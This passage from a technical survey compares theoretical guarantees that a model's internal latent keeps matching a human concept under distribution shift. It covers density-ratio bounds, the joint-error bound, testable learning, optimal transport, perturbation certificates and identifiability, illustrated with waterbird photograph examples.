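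The argument is weakest when someone chooses the inputs, as Li and colleagues did with one-token edits. Their attacks left the broad property readable from the activations, which would help a critic. But the critic also needs a sample of the attacks, and an attacker can change tactics after the sample is collected.

### Allowing for overlap

Old and new data often contain similar inputs. The critic's training objective is then contradictory, because it rewards agreeing with the latent on an old input and disagreeing with it on a nearly identical new one. *ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) shows that this can make the critic disagree more than necessary, which makes the ceiling too pessimistic.

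To fix this, they train another classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. They multiply the critic's reward for disagreeing on a new input by the estimated probability that the input is new, so inputs that resemble old ones count for less. This also assumes that, where the old and new data overlap, the latent is wrong no more often on new data than on old.

Mishra and Liu repeated most of the earlier image tests and added CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. With critics on logits and without domain-adversarial training, the average error fell from 15.3 to 11.9 points, but the share of ceilings that held fell from 98.9% to 93.4%, below the 99% that δ was meant to secure. With domain-adversarial training, the share fell from 75.0% to 73.3%. Mishra and Liu suspect that the method sometimes overestimates the overlap. For someone who needs a dependable ceiling, the tighter figure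 may not be worth the extra failures.

The added assumption can also fail when only the mix of inputs changes. The original and balanced sets overlap completely, since both contain all four kinds of waterbird photograph, but latent B is wrong far more often on the balanced set. Gradual weights reduce this problem. With equally large samples, a well-calibrated classifier would give a conflict photograph a 91% chance of coming from the balanced set, so training would still strongly reward the critic for disagreeing with B on it. A hard rule that ignored every photograph of a familiar kind would remove that reward entirely.

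## What can be guaranteed about worst-case divergence

Removing the 50 conflict cases from the 1,000 photographs of birds leaves 950 in which every waterbird is over water and every landbird is over land. The concepts "waterbird" and "water background" therefore have the same label on all 950 photographs, but opposite labels on every conflict case.

Any metric computed from a latent and these labelled photographs, such as accuracy, F1, AUROC or R-squared, has the same value for both concepts because it is calculated from the same numbers. But on a set that contains only conflict cases, the latent's divergence from "waterbird" and its divergence from "water background" add up to 100%, because each of its answers matches exactly one of the two. At least one of the divergences must therefore be 50% or more, so no upper bound below 50% can hold for both concepts.

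The argument works for any training distribution P and any concept c. Let c′ be a concept that agrees with c on the support of P and disagrees with it everywhere else. If a new distribution Q lies entirely outside the support, the latent's divergences from c and c′ on Q sum to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. If we know nothing about the concept outside the support, we can't guarantee a ceiling below 100%, because the concept might be the exact opposite of the latent there. This is true however many examples from P we collect. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, similarly conclude that a model has no guarantee on inputs with zero probability in training without further assumptions.

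This rules out only metrics that rely solely on the latent and labelled data from P. A few labelled photographs of gulls in forests would separate the two concepts. So would an intervention, such as replacing the background of a photograph from P, as long as people can label the result correctly. In the vault example they can't, so a human simulator would pass this test. Another option is to exclude c′ by assumption, limiting either how the inputs can change or which functions the concept could be. The guarantees that follow all need such assumptions, only some of which can be checked.

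### When familiar inputs become more common

Suppose that each input keeps its label and that no input becomes more than B times as likely. Then the latent's errors can't become more than B times as likely either:

D(Q) = Σ Q(x) × [z(x) ≠ c(x)] ≤ B × Σ P(x) × [z(x) ≠ c(x)] = B × D(P)

The bracket is 1 where the latent and the concept differ and 0 elsewhere. If they differ on 2% of the old data and B = 10, they differ on at most 20% of the new data.

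The original set of 1,000 photographs, which includes the conflict cases, shows how tight this bound is. Latents A and B both have 5% error on that set. This section calls them the bird latent and the background latent, because B also denotes the ratio.

| New mix | B | Ceiling for both latents | Bird latent | Background latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 10 | 50% | 5% | 50% |
| Correlation reversed | 19 | 95% | 5% | 95% |
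| Conflict cases only | 20 | 100% | 5% | 100% |

For this set of shifts, ordinary accuracy does bound the worst case. The ceiling is always exact for the background latent, because all its errors are in the cells that grow the most, but it is far too high for the bird latent. Both latents have the same error rate on the old data, so a tighter ceiling would need more information than the error rates.

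The bound fails if the new data contain something that P never produces, because the ratio is then a positive number divided by zero and B is infinite. In lecture slides on domain adaptation, Mohri uses the two conditions, no new support and unchanged labels, to define a special case called sample bias correction.

B can be very large even without new support. If twenty independent attributes each become 1.5 times as likely, inputs with all twenty become about 3,300 times as likely. B is also hard to check from samples, since the largest ratio may belong to an input too rare to appear in them. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024) points out that even testing whether two distributions are close can take a number of samples exponential in the number of dimensions. In practice, designers usually assume a value for B. The bound also multiplies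 any uncertainty about D(P) by B. If a latent makes no errors on 1,000 test inputs, its true error rate could still be about 0.3% (at 95% confidence). The bound is then 3% for B = 10, but for B = 1,000 it exceeds 100% and is no longer useful.

### The joint-error bound

A bound that Ben-David and colleagues published in 2010 allows new support. Chuang, Torralba and Jegelka (2020), in *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations*, restate it. In the notation used here, it is

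D(Q) ≤ D(P) + d(P, Q) + λ

To use it, we choose a class of yes-or-no functions that includes the latent, such as all linear probes on one layer. Any two functions in the class disagree at some rate on P and at some rate on Q, and d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The *joint error* λ is the lowest sum of old error and new error that any single function in the class achieves.

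To prove the bound, let h be the function that achieves λ. On the new data, the latent's error is at most its rate of disagreement with h plus h's error. That rate of disagreement is at most d higher on the new data than on the old. On the old data, it is at most the latent's error, D(P), plus h's error. Since h's errors on the two datasets sum to λ, the latent's error on the new data is at most D(P) + d + λ.

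Here are the terms for the background latent when the photographs change from the original mix to the balanced one:

| Functions in the class | D(P) | d | λ | Ceiling | True divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect bird detector, background detector and their opposites | 5% | 45% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Background detector and its opposite | 5% | 0% | 55% | 60% | 50% |

We can estimate D(P) from labelled old data and d from unlabelled data, but estimating λ requires labels for the new data. This doesn't matter in the first row, but in the second row nearly the whole ceiling comes from λ, so anyone who assumed λ was negligible would report a ceiling of 5%. This is the same representation failure that the disagreement discrepancy failed to detect.

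Since d depends on the whole class, it is the same for every latent in the class. Adding the bird latent to the first class leaves d at 45%, so the ceiling on that latent's divergence is also 50%, ten times the true value.

λ can't always be small, because no function can be right about both the old and new data if the same input is labeled differently in each. Federici and colleagues prove that the combined error on old and new data then has a lower bound that rises with how much the labels change.

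Domain-adversarial training and similar methods reduce d but don't necessarily reduce the error on new inputs. Chuang and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which the old and new inputs don't overlap and have slightly different class proportions. A complicated encoder can reduce the training objective (old error plus the distance between the encoder's outputs for old and new inputs) to zero and still get every new input wrong, by matching each new class to the wrong old one. The error then appears in λ, which the objective doesn't include. A linear encoder has a slightly worse objective but the lowest possible error on the new inputs. In their experiments, adding too many layers to the encoder raised the error on new data by 19.8% when the inputs shifted from plain handwritten digits to digits blended with photographs.

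### Accept with a certificate or reject

Computing d is another obstacle. According to Klivans and colleagues, all known algorithms take exponential time even for basic classes such as *halfspaces*, functions that compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as a linear probe does. They therefore drop the requirement to give an answer for every shift. In *testable learning with distribution shift*, an algorithm receives labelled old data and unlabelled new data, and either rejects or accepts and returns a classifier. It must satisfy two conditions:

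- Soundness: with high probability, if it accepts, the classifier's error on the new data is at most ε.
- Completeness: if the old and new inputs have the same distribution, it accepts with high probability.

Without the completeness requirement, an algorithm that always rejected would qualify. The method assumes that the concept belongs to a known class and that the old inputs have a known type of distribution, such as a Gaussian, but it assumes nothing about the new inputs.

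The test can certify inputs outside the training support, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the concept is "x is above some threshold", all the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and their labels show that the threshold is between 0.49 and 0.51. All thresholds in that range agree on every input outside it. If at most 1% of the new inputs fall inside the range, a latent with its threshold at 0.50 is wrong on at most 1% of them, even if most of the new inputs are near 100. The rival concept c′ from the impossibility argument is ruled out because it flips above 1, so it isn't a single threshold. But if the true concept is "x is between 0.5 and 50", the training labels are the same, the test still accepts, and the latent is wrong about every input near 100.

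For more complicated classes, the algorithm compares *moments*, which are averages of products of the input coordinates. It rejects if the moments of the new inputs, up to some degree, differ too much from those of the old ones. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses its sign as the classifier. The method works because the squared gap between two polynomials is itself a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If the gap is ax + b, for example, its average square is

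a² × mean(x²) + 2ab × mean(x) + b²

A quadratic polynomial has the same average over any two sets of inputs with the same mean and mean square, even if the sets share no inputs. To extend this from polynomials to a yes-or-no concept, Klivans and colleagues require that the concept lie between two polynomials on every input, and that the average squared gap between those polynomials be small on the training data.

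When no function in the class fits both datasets perfectly, the error bound rises from ε to ε plus a constant multiple of λ. Some dependence on λ is provably unavoidable. Suppose the new inputs have exactly the old distribution, but the labels may have changed on a share λ of them. Completeness requires the algorithm to accept, and the unlabelled inputs look the same whether or not the labels changed. Whatever classifier the algorithm returns, its errors in the two cases add up to at least λ, so its error is at least λ/2 in one of them. Acceptance therefore certifies that the error is not much worse than the class allows, but it certifies a small error only if λ is already known to be small.

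Testable learning can also take much more time than ordinary learning. For convex sets, ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of dimensions, while any testable learner needs time exponential in the number of dimensions. Moment matching also takes a lot of computation in high dimensions, since activations with 4,096 dimensions have about 12 trillion moments of degree four or less.

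*Efficient Discrepancy Testing for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2024) brings the method closer to the problem of checking an existing latent. Its tester takes a fixed classifier and measures how much the classifier's disagreement with any function in a chosen neighbourhood can grow from the old data to the new. Rosenfeld and Garg approximated this quantity by training a critic, whereas the tester proves a bound that holds for every function in the neighbourhood. The bound is useful only if the true concept is in that neighbourhood. Some of the paper's algorithms also accept whole families of new distributions instead of only the old one, so they are less likely to reject a harmless shift.

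How much tolerance costs is clear from a formula in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026). The algorithm must accept whenever no event's probability changes by more than θ, and its error ceiling is

λ_new + (λ_old + opt) / (θ + ε) + 2(θ + ε)

λ_new and λ_old are the errors of a single function that does well on both datasets, and opt is the lowest error on the old data. If all three are 1%, the best choice is θ + ε = 10%, which still leaves an upper bound of 41%. With perfect labels and a perfect fit, only the last term of the bound remains.

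*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows how to convert an algorithm that accepts or rejects whole datasets into one that abstains on individual inputs, so an entire dataset need not be rejected when only some of its inputs are unusual.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to neural networks. If the algorithm accepts the new data, its root-mean-square error on that data is at most the lowest training error in the class, plus λ, plus ε. The old inputs can have any distribution with sufficiently thin tails. The new inputs can have any distribution, but their labels must not be too extreme, and the paper proves that some condition of this kind is necessary.

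The algorithm runs in polynomial time for bounded inputs and networks with one hidden layer of smooth sigmoid units. For a broader class of networks, its running time is exponential, and the exponent doubles with each extra layer and roughly doubles when ε is halved. The algorithm fits its own predictor by a form of polynomial regression and does not certify an already trained network. So the result covers deep networks in principle, but it is far from certifying a probe on a large language model.

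### Pairing old inputs with new ones

Distance offers another way to handle new support. *Optimal transport* pairs the old inputs with the new ones so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. Chen and Xia built a bound from this in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025), and revised it in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026). For a latent that outputs a score, with absolute error as the measure, it simplifies to

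new error ≤ old error + L × (average distance between partners) + (average label difference between partners)

L is the *Lipschitz constant* of the score, the most it can change per unit of distance. Suppose the old error is 0.02, L is 0.5, partners are 0.2 apart and their labels differ by 0.03 on average. The ceiling is then 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.15. (Chen and Xia add a small penalty that makes the pairing unique, which slightly increases the distance term.)

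Some earlier bounds compared the old and new labels of the same input, which is meaningless for an input that the old distribution never produces. Comparing partners avoids this problem, but the last term requires labels for the new data. With those labels, the new error can be measured directly, so the bound isn't much use as a warning before deployment, though it is more useful for diagnosis. In a contest to predict the stability of enzymes, Chen and Xia trained a small network on 60 enzyme families and tested it on 120 others. The estimated bounds were mostly just above the actual errors, and the label term was large, so they attribute the contestants' poor results to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. On PACS, a set of photographs and drawings of objects, the bound followed the error's trend but was much looser.

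We could avoid needing new labels by assuming that the concept also changes gradually, with Lipschitz constant K. The ceiling is then the old error plus (L + K) times the average distance. This is a strong assumption for a yes-or-no concept. If activations mostly encode the background, those for a waterbird in a forest may be very close to those for a landbird in a forest, and K would have to be very large to allow opposite labels.

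The distance is also hard to estimate. The usual estimate is too high, and its bias shrinks so slowly in high dimensions that halving it in 70 dimensions could take about 10²¹ times as much data. Chen and Xia estimate the bias by splitting each dataset in half and measuring the apparent distance between the halves. Their correction worked well in simulations, but it can push the estimate below the true distance, which may make the computed ceiling too low. Their convergence theorems for the distance and label terms also do not apply in the same setting, because the first requires the penalty to be zero and the second requires it to be positive.

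### Small changes to individual inputs

A *perturbation certificate* is a proof that a latent gives the same answer for every input within a distance r of a given one. If a linear probe's score is 3 above the threshold and its weight vector has length 2, no change to the activations of length less than 1.5 can flip the answer. But an attacker changes the input, so we also need a limit on how far the activations can move in response. If each unit of change in the input moves them by at most 100 units, the certified distance r is 0.015. This limit is called a Lipschitz constant, and Chen and Xia note that Lipschitz constants for large modern networks remain difficult to analyse.

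For short texts, we could check every permitted edit instead. Each 15-token text in the tests on sparse autoencoders had about 2.5 million possible one-token replacements, and checking them all is feasible for a single text. With two replacements, the number of possible edits rises to about 3 trillion.

Suppose a latent is both correct and certified on 90% of inputs from P. Moving every input by less than r then produces a divergence of at most 10%, apart from sampling error in the 90%. This bounds the worst case over a stated set of distributions, but only if the concept is also constant within each certified region. If the certified region around "The earth orbits the sun" included the same sentence with "not" inserted, the latent would give both sentences the same label and be wrong about one of them. A larger certified region therefore helps only if every input in it has the same correct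 label.

For some kinds of input, a designer can reasonably guarantee that small changes preserve the label. For example, changing every pixel of a photograph by an invisible amount won't turn a gull into a sparrow. A certificate that a latent's output stays the same under these small changes doesn't cover larger changes that also preserve the label, such as a new background. The background latent could have a certificate for every original photograph it gets right, 95% of the total, and still fail on every conflict case.

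Ordinary testing can't replace a proof when the model comes from an untrusted source. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can hide a flaw in it that no efficient test will find.

### Recovering the variables behind the data

An *identifiability theorem* gives conditions under which training must recover the variables that generated the data. If the concept is one of those variables, the conditions imply that a learned variable matches it, without any need to measure the match on a test set.

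Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, prove such a theorem for a world model that predicts its own future latents. They start from an earlier result about LeJEPA, a method for training such models. If the world's state consists of independent Gaussian variables that all change in the same random way over time, a perfectly trained model recovers the state up to a rotation, which can mix the variables. For example, if u and v are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the pair (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 has exactly the same distribution as u and v, so no statistic of the latents alone can identify the original pair. If u is the position of a cup and v the position of a knife, a robot that changes one of the mixed latents moves both.

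DSReg resolves this by choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies between latents and parts of the observation. Suppose u affects only the first pixel and v only the second. The original pair then has two dependencies, while the rotated pair has four, since each mixed latent affects both pixels. Zheng and colleagues prove that minimizing the number of dependencies recovers every latent, up to order and sign, provided that no two latents affect exactly the same set of observed quantities and that the effects of different latents don't cancel out. The version they ran minimizes a smoother quantity than this number, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it.

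The experiments matched the theory. The method recovered the variables nearly perfectly when they affected different sets of quantities, even if the sets differed by only one. When two variables affected identical sets, the method recovered the pair but couldn't separate them. All the tests used simulated or rendered data, where the true variables were known. On real video, nobody could check directly whether the hidden variables were Gaussian and independent, or which pixels each one affected. Correlated variables, like size and viewing angle in the tests on Shapes3D, would violate the independence assumption.

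If the conditions do hold, the guarantee is broad. A Gaussian gives some probability to every region of the state space, so no combination of values is entirely new. A perfectly trained model would therefore keep its agreement even if the frequencies of states changed later. But this requires unlimited data, because a finite sample contains few or no rare states. It also requires states to produce observations in the same way as before, and a new camera or a repainted room would change that. The theorem also doesn't match the latent variables to human words, so someone still has to find out which one is the cup's position, and a concept such as "dangerous" may not correspond to any single variable.

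### The guarantees compared

The table leaves out sampling error, which affects every ceiling estimated from data.

| Guarantee | Data needed | Assumption | Shifts covered | What a failed assumption costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density ratio | Labelled old data and a value for B | Labels stay the same, and no input becomes more than B times as likely | Any reweighting within that limit | With new support, divergence can reach 100% |
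| Joint-error bound | Labelled old data, unlabelled new data | The joint error λ is small | Any shift, including new support | The reported ceiling can be too low by as much as λ |
| Testable learning | Labelled old data, unlabelled new data | The concept is close to a known class, and the old inputs have a suitable distribution | Those that pass the test | The algorithm can accept a classifier with a large error |
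| Optimal transport | Labelled old and new data | The latent's score changes gradually, at a known maximum rate | Any shift, including new support | The ceiling is too low if the assumed rate is too low |
| Perturbation certificate | Labelled old data and access to the network | The concept is constant within each certified region | Movement of each old input by less than r | The latent provably keeps an answer that has become wrong |
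| Identifiability (DSReg) | Unlabelled old data, plus some way to name the latents | Independent Gaussian variables with distinct effects that don't cancel | Changes in how often states occur, with the same observation process | Latents mix several variables, possibly with no loss of predictive accuracy |
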